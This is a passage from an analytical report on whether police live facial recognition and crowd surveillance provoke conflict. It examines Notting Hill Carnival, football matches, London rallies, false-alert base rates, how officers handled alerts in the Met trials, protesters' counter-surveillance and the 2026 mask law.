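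To find out whether surveillance provokes conflict, researchers would need to check whether people at the protests that still went ahead fought the police more or less often as the technology spread. Beraja and colleagues instead counted how often unrest occurred.

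## What happened when police scanned real crowds?

British police have used live facial recognition (LFR) at a street carnival, outside football grounds and near one protest march. They usually published how many people they arrested, and sometimes how many faces they scanned, but much less about how the crowds behaved. These events are also poor tests of whether scanning provokes conflict, because police tend to take the cameras where they already expect trouble, which would make scanned events look worse than others. Police also tend to send thousands of extra officers, which could make them look better.

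### Notting Hill Carnival

Notting Hill Carnival, a celebration of Caribbean culture in west London, attracts around a million people over two days each August. *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026), a critical report by a Green member of the London Assembly, traces the Met's use of live facial recognition back to a trial there in 2016, which the force repeated in 2017. In 2017 police aimed to keep suspected troublemakers away by looking for people who had previous arrests or were on bail, according to Biometric Update's *Police deploying facial recognition at London’s Notting Hill Carnival*. SAN's *UK police deploy facial recognition at London’s Notting Hill Carnival* reports that Mark Rowley, the Met commissioner, has since conceded that the early trials did not build public confidence.

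The Met brought the cameras back in 2025, but only on the approaches to Notting Hill Carnival. Officers were looking for people who were wanted, missing or under court orders meant to prevent sexual offences (Jacques, 2025, *MPS to use live facial recognition cameras at Notting Hill Carnival*). Eleven civil liberties and anti-racist groups had asked Rowley to drop the plan because they considered the technology racially biased (Statewatch, 2025, *Facial recognition cameras too racially biased to use at Notting Hill carnival*). Garbett objected that people dancing and celebrating their heritage would be "scanned and tracked like potential criminals".

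In 2026 the Met expanded the operation and announced cameras at Carnival itself as well as on the approaches. The 2024 figures below come from The Independent's *More than 500 people were arrested at Notting Hill Carnival*. The later figures come from two Met announcements, *Carnival sees a reduction in serious violence as officers make 528 arrests* and *Notting Hill Carnival policing operation*.

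| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFR | None | On the approaches | On the approaches and at the event |
| All arrests | 349 | 528 | 636 |
| Arrests after an LFR alert | None | 61 | 121 |
| Serious violence | Two murders | Four knife attacks, none life-threatening | Two to four knife attacks, none life-threatening |

(The 2026 range is there because the Met reported two slashings on the Sunday, then one stabbing and one slashing in its Monday evening update, without making clear whether the second figure covered both days.)

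Live facial recognition led directly to some of the additional arrests at Carnival, and officers also made extensive use of stop and search, so the rise in arrests does not mean that Carnival became more disorderly.

The fall in serious violence is harder to interpret. The Met said LFR had contributed to it in 2025 (Jaffer, 2025, *Met Police boss explains decision to not use facial recognition*). But the force also had more than 7,000 officers on duty each day, used knife arches and stopped and searched people. In 2026 it added bail conditions that barred more than 330 people from attending, and the organisers took over much of the crowd management. Murders at Carnival are also so rare that a fall from two to none could be chance.

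According to the Met's 2026 announcement, officers stopped 86 registered sex offenders after LFR alerts and arrested seven of them for breaking their conditions. The 68 weapons police found, including a handgun, came from stop and search. The Met's figures don't show whether LFR helped police catch anyone who would have stabbed someone.

*MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), the Metropolitan Police's log of every operation, records about 292,700 faces scanned at four sites over the two days, though anyone who walked past the cameras twice presumably counts twice. Its entries add up to 221 alerts, roughly one for every 1,300 faces, and 129 arrests, slightly more than the announcement gives.

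Carnival is a useful test of the claim that surveillance provokes conflict, because it meets several of the conditions under which people seem most likely to take offence. Many Black Londoners have told Garbett that they feel over-policed, campaigners had publicly called the cameras racist, and the Met had not scanned other large events that summer in the same way. But the Met described the mood in 2026 as "overwhelmingly positive and celebratory" and reported no confrontation over the cameras in its updates. This doesn't fit a strong version of the claim, in which scanning a distrustful crowd usually leads to trouble.

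A weaker version of the theory could still be true, because police were describing their own operation and might not mention jeering at a camera van. The number of assaults on officers would be the most useful statistic, since the theory predicts hostility towards the police in particular. In 2025 police made 55 arrests for assaults on officers, two of whom needed hospital treatment. The 2026 updates mention such assaults but give no total, so they don't show whether assaults rose or fell when the Met added cameras.

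The worst event of the 2026 Carnival was the death of a man who went into a canal after running from officers. They had tried to stop him on his way to Carnival on the Monday afternoon. The Met referred the case to the police watchdog. Its account gives no reason for the stop and does not mention facial recognition, so there are no grounds for connecting the death with the cameras.

### Football matches

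South Wales Police used live facial recognition (LFR) at two matches between Swansea City and Cardiff City, whose supporters have a long history of fighting each other. At the first, in Swansea in October 2019, some fans wore Halloween masks in protest, according to the North Wales Police and Crime Commissioner's *Police boss blasts facial ID technology football matches*. The cameras found nobody on the watchlist, according to Identity Week's *UK police target football fans with facial recognition cameras*. The force still used them again when the clubs met in Cardiff in January 2020.

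Fans and rights campaigners protested in Cardiff that day. "I think we're all being treated as criminals," a masked protester told ITV News (*Fans stage protest against use of facial recognition technology*, 2020). The police replied that the cameras were meant to keep fans safe and prevent the kind of disorder that had affected the fixture before. They had used LFR at a football match only three times in more than two and a half years, which may help explain why fans of these two clubs felt singled out.

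The masked fan in Cardiff described almost exactly the feeling people would need to have for surveillance to provoke conflict. He said "we", and he took the scan as an accusation against everyone. But he and the others expressed their anger through a planned protest, and ITV News mentions no violence. Much of the reaction came at the second match, after fans had had more than two months to talk about the first. Looking only at behaviour on the day of a scan could therefore miss a grievance that was still growing.

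Neither ITV News nor the other reports on the Welsh matches give the number of faces that police scanned or the number of arrests. In London the position is the reverse, because the Met publishes those numbers but nothing about how fans reacted. Answering a freedom of information request, the Metropolitan Police listed four football matches where it had used LFR between September 2023 and April 2024. The 2026 log has three more operations up to mid-October that were evidently for football:

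| 2026 operation | Faces scanned | Alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streets near Tottenham Hotspur's ground, 22 February | 33,332 | 6 | 3 |
| Arsenal v Chelsea, 6 September | 10,525 | 6 | 0 |
| Millwall v West Ham, 19 September | 7,171 | 6 | 3 |

Police made six arrests from about 51,000 faces scanned, which is few if the purpose was to remove troublemakers from the crowd. The log cannot show whether the scanning deterred them, because it does not record disorder. Millwall against West Ham is among the most hostile fixtures in English football, and a comparison of disorder at this match and at earlier ones policed without LFR would have been more useful than the number of arrests.

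### The two Unite the Kingdom rallies

The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison at a protest involves two Unite the Kingdom rallies in central London, led by the far-right activist Tommy Robinson. Both ended around Whitehall and Parliament Square. The Met used live facial recognition near the second rally but not at the first.

The first was on 13 September 2025. Between 110,000 and 150,000 people came, far more than the organisers had expected and too many to fit into Whitehall and Parliament Square. According to the Metropolitan Police's *26 officers injured in disorder at central London protest*, some people left the crush along the Embankment, but large groups ignored police directions and tried to reach Whitehall through side streets. Some of those streets were meant to be empty, and others held counter-protesters. When officers blocked the way, some of the crowd kicked and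 punched them and threw bottles and flares. Twenty-six officers were injured, four of them seriously.

This serious outbreak of violence against the police happened at an event without facial recognition. Police say it began when a crowd short of space met a line of officers, similar to how the trouble on Westminster Bridge started in 1988. Only the police version is available here, and marchers might describe the order of events differently.

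The Met parked a mobile CCTV van near the rally to watch the crowd build up. Officers were asked about facial recognition, so the force announced on social media that the van was not using it, in a post reproduced by The Canary (2025), a left-wing news site. Someone who believed the van was scanning faces could have resented it just as much as if it had been, so LFR may affect a crowd even at an event where police don't use it.

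The second rally was on 16 May 2026, the same day as a rival march for Nakba Day, which commemorates the displacement of Palestinians in 1948. About 60,000 people joined Robinson's march and 15,000 to 20,000 joined the Nakba Day march. Both passed without major clashes.

| | 13 September 2025 | 16 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LFR | None | Near King's Cross, away from the march routes |
| People at Robinson's rally | 110,000 to 150,000 | About 60,000 |
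| Police on duty | About 1,500 | About 4,000 across London |
| Opponents | At the other end of Whitehall | Beyond a closed buffer zone |
| Arrests of rally participants | 22 | 20 |
| Harm to officers | 26 injured, four seriously | Four assaulted, none seriously |

The Met reported 25 arrests on the evening of the September rally, Rowley later said 24, and the force then gave 23 in a freedom of information reply, including one from the counter-protest. In May police arrested 43 people across the two protests: 20 from Robinson's rally, 12 from the Nakba Day march and 11 whom they could not connect with either. The assault figures come from Al Jazeera's *Tens of thousands march in London in far-right and pro-Palestine protests* (2026).

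Arrests are a bad measure of disorder here. Police arrested about one in 3,000 of the people at Robinson's May rally and at most one in 5,000 in September, although the May rally was calmer. The difference probably reflects how many officers were free to make arrests and how readily they made them. In a briefing three days before the May rally, transcribed in *4,000 officers prepare for day of protest in central London*, the Metropolitan Police promised a "zero-tolerance approach" and said that more than 50 suspects from September remained unidentified.

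### Why the cameras can't take the credit or the blame

Violence fell sharply once the Met started using LFR, but the cameras were a small part of the May operation. Police closed off an area between Trafalgar Square, Buckingham Palace and Parliament Square, and metal barriers surrounded Nelson's Column (Sylhet Mirror, *Forty-three arrests after enormous £4.5m police operation keeps rival protests apart*, 2026). There was roughly one officer for every 20 protesters, compared with one for every 70 to 100 in September. The Met fixed the routes and finishing times, gave officers extra powers to search people and remove masks, and for the first time made organisers responsible for what their speakers said. The government had also barred 11 foreign activists from entering the country, and Elon Musk, who had told the September crowd to "fight back or die", did not appear.

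LFR can reduce trouble by removing people or by deterring them. In May it removed almost nobody relevant to the protests. Police scanned 13,111 faces at King's Cross in a little over four hours, with three alerts and three arrests, according to the log. All three people had missed court dates, and none had any link with either protest, according to *Police share breakdown of 43 arrests made during two rival London protests*, a Sky News report on the website of local radio station Vibe 107.6.

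Most marchers probably never passed a camera. The number of faces scanned at King's Cross was less than a quarter of the number of Robinson's supporters, and many of those faces must have belonged to ordinary travellers, since a routine operation at the station in April had scanned 26,343 faces in five hours. The Sylhet Mirror reported a second camera at Euston, but the log has no entry for it.

Deterrence is more plausible, because the Met announced the cameras in advance and people who feared arrest could have stayed at home. The crowd was less than half the size of September's. But the cameras might also have kept cautious, law-abiding people away, and others might have lost interest or disliked the heavy policing. Nobody can tell how many of the missing tens of thousands stayed away for each reason without asking people who came in September but not in May.

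Critics of LFR have just as little evidence. Police arrested ten people at the rally for public order offences and two for assaulting emergency workers, but none of the reports links those incidents to the scanning. The cameras may have made a few people angrier, and the presence of 4,000 officers may have kept them from showing it.

The Met's choice of event is a further problem. It used LFR in May because it had intelligence that some attendees were likely to threaten public safety, and September's violence was presumably one reason for its concern. An unusually violent rally is often followed by a quieter one whatever the police do. Rowley had said that an earlier protest by the same organisers caused no significant trouble, so the May rally may have been a return to normal.

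The May operation does bear on the wider theory about police tactics. It was high-profile policing on a very large scale, with riot equipment and armoured vehicles on standby, and it did not produce a riot. At Euro 2000, too, heavier policing of increased-risk matches made no significant difference to the amount of disorder. Perhaps marchers who remembered September thought the police had good reason to be there in such numbers. But officers also controlled the streets so tightly that a resentful crowd would have had few chances to act.

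### "Two-tier" scanning

The Met used LFR on the route to Robinson's rally but not for the Nakba Day march. The European Conservative's *Met Police Faces Two-Tier Row Over Facial Recognition at Robinson Rally* reports that Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, called this "two-tier justice" against "patriotic Brits". Chris Philp, the Conservative shadow home secretary, objected more mildly. He supported using LFR to catch wanted criminals but wanted police to use it in every relevant setting. He said earlier Nakba Day protests had included support for banned terrorist groups.

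The Met cited its intelligence about people likely to attend Robinson's rally. James Harman, the senior officer who gave the briefing, said the cameras would be away from the assembly points, rally sites and routes of both protests. But he also said police had routinely made arrests at the pro-Palestinian marches for hate offences and for supporting terrorist organisations. Anyone who suspected the Met of bias could ask why those arrests did not justify scanning at the marches too. The likely answer is that police expected violence from some of Robinson's supporters and mainly unlawful speech from some of the pro-Palestinian marchers, but the Met did not say so.

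Eight months earlier, people had made the opposite complaint, that the Met scanned people going to Carnival in August 2025 but did not use the cameras at Robinson's march in September. In a freedom of information request, one person called this a disproportionate use of police resources against Black events. The Met replied that it had no intelligence suggesting that individuals at the march would threaten public safety. Rowley defended the decision by pointing to Carnival's record of killings and stabbings, and said the force had to be especially careful at protests because scanning might seem to have a chilling effect.

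Given what happened on 13 September, the intelligence was either wrong or incomplete, which weakens it as a justification. Outsiders also can't check whether the Met applies the test evenly. Its policy does not require officers to record a decision not to use LFR, so there are no notes to show why it scanned one crowd and not another.

The complaints suggest that marchers can come to share a grievance about scanning without discussing it at the cameras. Politicians and journalists can tell supporters beforehand that the police have singled out people like them, and that message can reach marchers who never go near King's Cross. The provocation claim looks more plausible if a shared sense of "us" forms this way than if it comes from the scan itself. But the people quoted were politicians and commentators, and it is unknown whether the marchers agreed with them. If they did, they did not fight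 the police over it.

### Paris 2024

France tried a different kind of surveillance at the 2024 Olympics in Paris. A law passed the year before let police and transport operators run software on security-camera footage to look for eight kinds of event, including abandoned objects, people moving against the flow and dangerous crowding. The law did not allow facial recognition. An official committee under Christian Vigouroux, a senior administrative judge, reported in early 2025 that the software was fairly good at detecting people who entered closed areas, but that its results were uneven for crowd density and poor for some other tasks, such as detecting sudden crowd movements.

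The French trial shows that governments can evaluate crowd software independently, and that success on one task doesn't carry over to others. It is much weaker evidence on whether surveillance provokes conflict, because the software did not try to identify anyone, and a good score for spotting intruders doesn't measure the mood of the people on camera.

### What the police didn't record

No British force appears to have measured how a crowd's attitudes changed when it used LFR. The Met's log records the length of each operation, the size of the watchlist, and the numbers of faces scanned, alerts and arrests, but not whether people argued with officers, covered their faces or turned back. Garbett complains that the Met expanded LFR without evaluating its effectiveness. The force has promised to evaluate its fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, but those cover a shopping street.

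There is a little evidence about who might stay away. In a 2019 report that Garbett cites, the London Policing Ethics Panel, which advises the mayor, found that younger people and people from Asian, Black and mixed ethnic groups were much more likely to say they would avoid events with LFR. People don't always do what they say in a survey, and Carnival still draws enormous crowds. But if some of them do stay away, we can't tell from the good behaviour of those who come how the absent people would have reacted.

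Carnival would be a practical place to study this further, because the Met already scans people on some approach roads. Researchers could ask people arriving by scanned and unscanned roads the same questions about the police, then ask them again as they leave. Observers at both kinds of site could record how people treat officers, as Adang and Cuvelier's teams did at Euro 2000.

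## Do automated alerts change how officers treat a crowd?

Surveillance could provoke conflict even if nobody in the crowd knows about it, because officers act on the alerts. If alerts lead police to stop more people, or to see everyone present as more dangerous, the crowd will react to the officers.

### What officers already believe

Police can see a crowd as dangerous without automated alerts. The public-order officers studied in *Crowd action as intergroup process* thought most people in crowds were ordinary, but that a small antisocial minority tried to exploit the mindlessness of the rest, so they regarded every crowd as potentially dangerous. Stott concluded from his survey of Belgian gendarmes that their view of England fans at Euro 2000 was consistent with using force fairly indiscriminately.

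Both studies are more than 20 years old and recorded what officers thought rather than what they did. But the belief that a few troublemakers lead others astray is also a good argument for a watchlist. The ESIM also supports picking out individuals, and an officer who knows which person to approach may feel less need to clear the street.

However, an officer who receives an alert every few minutes may conclude that the crowd is full of criminals, especially if he already suspects it. Vaguer labels from crowd analytics might have the same effect. An "anomaly" in the Drishti system is only an unusual density, but a commander who hears of three anomalies in ten minutes may imagine three fights. No known study has tested how officers respond to that word.

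### Why rare targets make wrong alerts common

Suppose that 50,000 people walk past the cameras on their way to an event, and 20 of them are on the watchlist. The true alert rate, t, is the chance that the software flags someone who is on the list. The false alert rate, f, is the chance that it flags someone who isn't. If N people pass and W of them are on the list, the share of alerts that are wrong is

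f(N − W) / [f(N − W) + tW].

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, provides realistic rates in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), its test of the software that Essex Police use. For a watchlist of 18,000 pictures, the laboratory estimated a true alert rate of 89% and a false alert rate of 1 in 5,700. At those rates, officers at the imaginary event would receive about 18 correct alerts and nine false ones. A third of the alerts would be wrong, even though the software would wrongly flag fewer than one in 5,000 innocent people.

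The number of correct alerts depends on how many wanted people turn up, but the number of false alerts hardly does. If only two wanted people came, officers would still receive about nine false alerts, alongside two correct ones. The table shows the share of alerts that would be wrong in a crowd of 50,000, assuming a true alert rate of 89% throughout.

| False alert rate | 2 people on the list | 20 people on the list | 200 people on the list |
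|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (College of Policing guideline) | 97% | 74% | 22% |
| 1 in 5,700 (laboratory estimate) | 83% | 33% | 5% |
| 1 in 300,000 (roughly what the Met reports) | 9% | 1% | Under 1% |

The College of Policing suggests that the false alert rate should be below 1 in 1,000 in most operations. A force at that limit would receive about 68 alerts at the imaginary event, 50 of them wrong. Officers who believed every alert would think the crowd was much more criminal than it was.

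Fussey (2025), in *Facial recognition*, objects to the way police usually present accuracy. If a system scans 100,000 people and wrongly flags 100, police can call it more than 99% accurate, which hides the 100 people they may have stopped for nothing. He argues that facial recognition will always look effective when measured this way.

When Cardiff hosted football's Champions League final in June 2017, 2,297 of the 2,470 alerts (93%) were false, according to figures South Wales Police later published. That was an extreme case, and in August 2025 the force said it had had no false alerts for several years, according to Computer Weekly.

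Even with better software, the rarity of wanted people in a crowd still matters. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London stations. The false alert rate was tiny, but the only reported match was wrong, and no arrests came directly from facial recognition.

### How officers handled alerts in London

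The best evidence on how officers treat alerts comes from the Met's early trials of live facial recognition. Fussey and Murray (2019), academics at Essex University, studied the last six, held in Stratford, Soho and Romford between June 2018 and February 2019. These trials took place in busy shopping and entertainment areas rather than at protests or matches. Their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* draws on observation in the control rooms, conversations with officers on the street, and police briefings.

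The researchers could analyse 42 alerts. Officers rejected 16 and judged the other 26 credible enough to stop the person. They lost four of those people in the crowd and checked the identity of the other 22. The system had identified eight of them correctly and 14 incorrectly.

Officers didn't simply obey the software. If every alert they rejected was wrong, their checks raised the share of matches that were correct from about one in five to more than one in three. But they did not reject any alert until the third trial. One officer said at a briefing that the system was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system", although officers were also told at briefings that an alert alone proved nothing.

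Fussey and Murray describe a "presumption to intervene". Officers in the van sometimes radioed a description to colleagues while still deciding whether the match was credible, and each time, police tried to stop the person. At the second Romford trial, the practice was to intervene when officers in the van disagreed.

Handheld devices strengthened this tendency. They received alerts at the same time as the control room and also showed matches below the system's threshold. Officers on the street never refused a control room decision to stop someone, but they often overrode decisions not to. At the second Romford trial, they made the deciding call at least five times. Two of the people they stopped were on the watchlist, including one whose match the control room had rejected, and three were not.

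Weak matches caused most of the mistakes. The threshold was a similarity score of 0.55 out of 1. The report gives the scores for all 17 stops in Soho and Romford. All six stops with a score above 0.6 were correct, but only two of the other 11 were. A threshold just above 0.6 would have prevented nine mistaken stops but missed two people on the list.

One of those nine was a 14-year-old boy in school uniform. Five plainclothes officers surrounded him and led him by the wrists into a side street, where an identity check showed that he was not the person on the list. He was visibly distressed, and a woman shouted at the officers about the way they were treating children. The officers had acted on the match shown on their own devices, which the control room later judged not credible.

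In Romford, a false alert led to a heavy-handed stop that angered a bystander, which resembles the provocation claim on a very small scale. She was angry about how the officers treated the boy, and would probably have been just as angry if they had acted on a hunch. The argument went no further, but at a march, hundreds of people around her might have seen the boy as one of their own.

Time pressure made officers' checks less careful. Police who stood close to the cameras had only seconds to decide before the person walked past, and those who stood further away were more likely to lose the person. Similar clothing also made people hard to pick out. On one of the coldest days of the winter, officers had to look for a woman in a black coat with a fur hood, and at rugby internationals South Wales Police tried to describe individuals among supporters in red jerseys. Officers can therefore know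 from an accurate alert that a wanted person is present and still struggle to find them. This is probably hardest in dense, similarly dressed crowds, where picking out individuals matters most.

### Stopping people who avoid the cameras

The trials also gave officers a reason to stop people the software had not flagged. In Stratford, a briefing told them that turning back before the cameras was "not an indicator of suspicion", but described it as evidence that the system was disrupting crime. In Soho, officers were told to consider stopping people who intentionally avoided the cameras. The Met said it stopped nobody there for that reason, but Big Brother Watch said police had checked a young man who had pulled his scarf over his face because of the cold.

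Police made eight arrests at the first Romford trial, but only two resulted from camera alerts. Four of the others were of people who seemed to be avoiding the cameras. One had tried to hide his face, and a check on a handheld device showed he was wanted for a serious offence. The other three were searched and then arrested for drug offences. These arrests took up so many officers that the trial ended early.

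Another man who avoided the cameras was fined £90 for a public order offence. Campaigners said police had goaded him over a scarf across his mouth and chin, while police said he had become aggressive and abusive. One of the researchers watched video that shows the confrontation escalating. Early on, an officer photographed the man and compared his face with the watchlist, but found no match. Fussey and Murray ask how far the trial itself created the conditions for the conflict.

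If officers treat avoiding the scan as suspicious, the cameras can lead to a stop, a search and an argument. Four arrests on a shopping street are few, but a protest might have far more people with covered faces, some of them objecting to the cameras, as the masked football fans in South Wales did. If police stopped them all, blanket scanning would lead to something close to the indiscriminate stops that the ESIM links to conflict. This is an inference from a few incidents in one town, and police policy may have changed since 2019.

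### How accurate are the alerts now?

Official figures are much better than they were in those trials. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests and ten false alerts from more than three million faces in the year to September 2025. Officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. Even if the arrests were the only correct alerts, about 1% of alerts would have been wrong, compared with 64% of the stops that Fussey and Murray could check.

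Later figures are similar. The Metropolitan Police counted 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in a period it called "last year". Its *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026) reports one false alert among 470,000 passers-by, and 173 arrests, at fixed cameras in Croydon. Statewatch says the Met had not released the full evaluation, so outsiders can't check that figure. Police also can't confirm that an alert is false if the person disappears into the crowd before anyone checks, as four people did in the Essex University study.

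The laboratory test of the Essex Police software was independent but less like a real operation. It used video from 2022 of 401 volunteers walking repeatedly past LFR cameras in London and Cardiff. Researchers ran the video against 180,000 pictures, ten times the size of the larger watchlist they had in mind, so they divided the false alert rate by ten. The estimate of 1 in 5,700 comes from only seven false alerts, involving three people, so the true rate could easily be half or double that.

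Results from street use suggest that the estimate overstates false alerts. Essex Police scanned more than 353,000 faces in 22 operations with no false positives, according to ID Tech Wire's *Essex Police reports 57 arrests after live facial recognition evaluation* (2026). At the laboratory's rates, there would have been around 60 false positives with a watchlist of 18,000, or six with a watchlist of 1,800.

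The estimate may overstate how often the software finds people on the list. The volunteers walked in bright sunshine and were told not to look down at their phones. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports that in separate tests, Cambridge University found the software correctly identified just over half of the people on the watchlist. In the example above, that rate would raise the share of wrong alerts from a third to nearly half. The Met uses software from another company, NEC, so neither result applies directly to London.

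Police say that an officer always checks an alert before acting, but people are not very good at matching faces. In two standard tests of whether two photographs show the same person, error rates reached 32.5% and 34%, according to Policing Insight. Fussey argues that software can also prime officers to assume guilt, so the human check may be weaker than it sounds. He writes that British police can treat a match as reasonable suspicion for a stop and search, although the transport police do not allow this. In a tense crowd, whether a match can justify a search could matter more than better software.

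### Who gets the alerts?

False alerts that fall mostly on one ethnic group could give that group a reason to see the police as its opponent. Eight of the Met's ten false alerts were for people from Black backgrounds, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The Met said the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant.

Whether that is right depends on who walked past the cameras. If 40% of them had been Black, chance alone would produce eight or more Black people out of ten only about 1% of the time. If half had been Black, it would happen about 5% of the time. The watchlist also matters, because a list with many pictures of young Black men gives other young Black men more chances of a false match, even if the software works equally well for everyone.

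The threshold also affects who gets false alerts. At 55, the setting Essex Police use, the National Physical Laboratory found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups. At 50, white volunteers had no false alerts, while Black women had a false alert rate equivalent to about 1 in 375 with a watchlist of 18,000, which breaks the national guideline.

Cambridge University found that the software was significantly better at recognising Black people on the watchlist than other people on it. Essex Police paused its cameras, as Wilding and Booth reported in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, and started using them again in April 2026. The extra stops caused by this difference would all be of people on the watchlist, so counting false alerts would miss the problem. But people watching officers pull mostly Black people out of a crowd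 would not know how many wanted white people the software had missed.

Errors are much more common in the separate tool that police use to search the Police National Database after an event. Quinn reports in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* that its false match rate was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. Those searches happen away from the crowd, so they can't provoke anyone on the day, though a mistaken visit from the police might make someone angrier at the next march.

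### Do bystanders get rougher treatment?

No known study shows that alerts make officers rougher with the rest of a crowd. The Essex University study comes closest, because police stopped people the software had not flagged, and the confrontations over the boy and the man with the scarf turned nasty. But Fussey and Murray did not compare these streets with similar ones without cameras, where officers might also have stopped a man for pulling up his hood or running down a side street. They also saw uniformed officers patiently calm several confrontations with the public, so the cameras did not make every officer more aggressive.

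Nobody seems to have asked officers whether alerts make a crowd look more dangerous to them. In a simple experiment, researchers could show public-order officers the same film of a peaceful march, tell some of them about a series of alerts, and ask all of them which tactics they would choose. A version with "anomaly" messages would test the effect of crowd analytics as well.

Wrongful stops look like a minor problem in the Met's recent figures, at least on ordinary streets. Correct alerts may now matter more for relations with a crowd, because many don't end in an arrest. Essex Police officers stopped people 143 times after alerts and made 57 arrests, so about 60% of those stops did not lead to an arrest. At Notting Hill Carnival in 2026, few of the registered sex offenders officers stopped had broken their conditions.

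Police have good reasons for such checks, but bystanders see only that officers stop someone, perhaps search him, and let him go. They may reasonably assume he had done nothing wrong, and officers can hardly tell them that he is a registered sex offender. Even perfectly accurate software could therefore produce stops that look arbitrary to people nearby.

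## How do crowds react to being watched?

People who object to police cameras can put up with them or fight the police, but they can also cover their faces, film the officers, damage the equipment, stay at home or go to court. Whether a choice leads to a clash depends heavily on how the police respond.

### The spiral of surveillance and counter-surveillance

Protesters who try to escape monitoring can give police reasons to monitor them more. Ullrich and Knopp explain this as a "spiral of surveillance and counter-surveillance". The spiral can develop without anyone intending it. For example, police might film a march, and some marchers might cover their faces. Officers take the covered faces as a sign that people mean to break the law and bring more cameras next time, so more marchers see a reason to cover up.

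Their evidence, from 2011 to 2016, includes the group discussions, observations of demonstrations, activist literature, and interviews with protesters, journalists, politicians and police officers. They identified six kinds of response: taking the cameras into account, disguising themselves, hiding, attacking the cameras, filming the police in return (sousveillance), and cooperating with the police. A group's choice depends partly on how exposed its members are, how they see the conflict developing, and the group's habits for keeping people safe.

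The spiral resembles the ESIM because each side's precautions confirm the other's suspicions. But the spiral increases monitoring, which need not lead to more violence. Police and protesters could keep adding cameras and masks for years without fighting.

Filming the police could raise or lower the risk of conflict. Wilson (2012) warned that activists who do it may incriminate themselves, prompt the police to film them in return, or be removed from the protest, sometimes with disproportionate force. But Ullrich and Wollinger (2011), in *A surveillance studies perspective on protest policing*, point out that protesters' phone videos have provided evidence of police violence and gained a lot of publicity, which might make some officers more careful.

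Ullrich and Wollinger's history also suggests that protesters' behaviour only partly explains why monitoring grows. German police began with traffic-control cameras, which they used at a May Day march in Hannover in 1961. Equipment later became much cheaper. Police in Saxony started testing a camera drone in 2008 mainly because of football hooligans, though the law would also have let them fly it over demonstrations.

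Courts can also reverse the growth of surveillance. In 2008 Bavaria passed a law allowing police to film demonstrators whatever they were doing. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court suspended several parts of the law, and in 2010 Bavaria again required evidence of illegal activity before police could record. Officers could still watch a live overview without storing it, so marchers who saw a camera could not tell whether it was recording.

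### What observers saw in Berlin

Most research on police filming relies on what protesters remember. *Protestereignisse und Videoüberwachung in Berlin* (Knopp and Müller-Späth, 2017) instead reports what observers saw at 67 demonstrations in 2015 and 2016, most of them in Berlin. One to three observers mixed with the crowd at each event and took notes on the police cameras and how people responded to them.

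Police had video equipment at 41 of the 67 events, but at most of those 41 the observers did not see officers filming. Cameras were much more common at protests whose organisers were anarchist, communist or otherwise radically opposed to the existing order.

| Size of protest | Radical protests with police cameras | Other protests with police cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 people | 5 of 9 | 1 of 10 |
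| 100 to 1,000 people | 10 of 11 | 1 of 6 |
| Over 1,000 people | 6 of 9 | 3 of 5 |

Police also had cameras at 15 of the 17 events that included a counter-protest. Like British forces with facial recognition, they seem to have taken the cameras where they expected trouble. The team chose some events because it thought cameras were likely there, so the figures don't describe Berlin protests in general.

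The most common reactions to filming were verbal. Demonstrators chanted insults at the camera operators, and organisers announced over loudspeakers that the filming was unlawful and made the event look criminal. Some people shielded their faces, sometimes when no camera was in sight. One man told an observer he was sure police were filming him, though she could see no sign of it. Protesters also disagreed about their own filming, and the organisers of one march asked participants to stop because pictures posted online could put others at risk.

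At a counter-protest against the far-right Identitarian movement, police filming made an existing quarrel angrier but didn't start it. Demonstrators and police had a small scuffle, officers then started filming, and people shouted at them to put the camera away. However, the observers also saw an officer film a counter-protest against the same movement for no apparent reason, so people could have resented the cameras before the scuffle.

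At another march, somebody set off fireworks and police responded by filming large parts of the procession. People further away could not see what had prompted the filming. The misbehaviour of a few can thus lead police to monitor everyone, much as a few thrown bottles can lead them to baton-charge a whole crowd. But the marchers responded mostly with noise, and Knopp and Müller-Späth's list of countermeasures includes no attacks on cameras.

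The researchers admit that observers often had to stand behind the camera teams to check whether the teams were filming, and so lost sight of the demonstrators. The observers could easily have missed a gesture or a muttered complaint, though probably not a fight.

### Masks and the law

The risk from masks comes mostly from enforcing bans on them. A mask does not threaten anybody by itself, and a person who feels anonymous has one less reason to resent the cameras. A camera can watch a masked marcher without anyone touching him, but an officer who wants the mask off has to walk into the crowd, speak to him and perhaps arrest him in front of his friends. A mask ban therefore turns watching into the kind of police contact that the ESIM describes.

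In England and Wales the law changed on 29 June 2026, as Byline Times (2026) reported. Police already had a power, under section 60AA of a 1994 act, to order people in a designated area to remove face coverings that they were wearing mainly as a disguise. Under the new Crime and Policing Act, wearing one in a designated area is itself a crime, with a penalty of up to a month in prison and a £1,000 fine. Liberty's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a guide by the civil liberties group, explains that an inspector can designate an area if he or she reasonably believes three things:

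- a protest is taking place there or may do so;
- the protest is likely to involve offences, or already has;
- the designation would help to prevent or limit them.

Liberty says a designation can last up to 24 hours. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) gives a limit of 48 hours, which may include an extension.

The government argues that the old power had a loophole, since people could uncover their faces when an officer told them to and cover them again round the corner. It also says some protesters wear masks to avoid conviction. The law makes exceptions for health, religion and work, but not for wanting to avoid surveillance, which Liberty lists among the reasons people cover their faces. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records a member of the House of Lords objecting that the same bill promoted facial recognition at protests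 while making it a crime to hide from it. Whetton had already argued in *Legislating against concealing identity at protests* (2025) that the offence might conflict with the rights to free expression and assembly.

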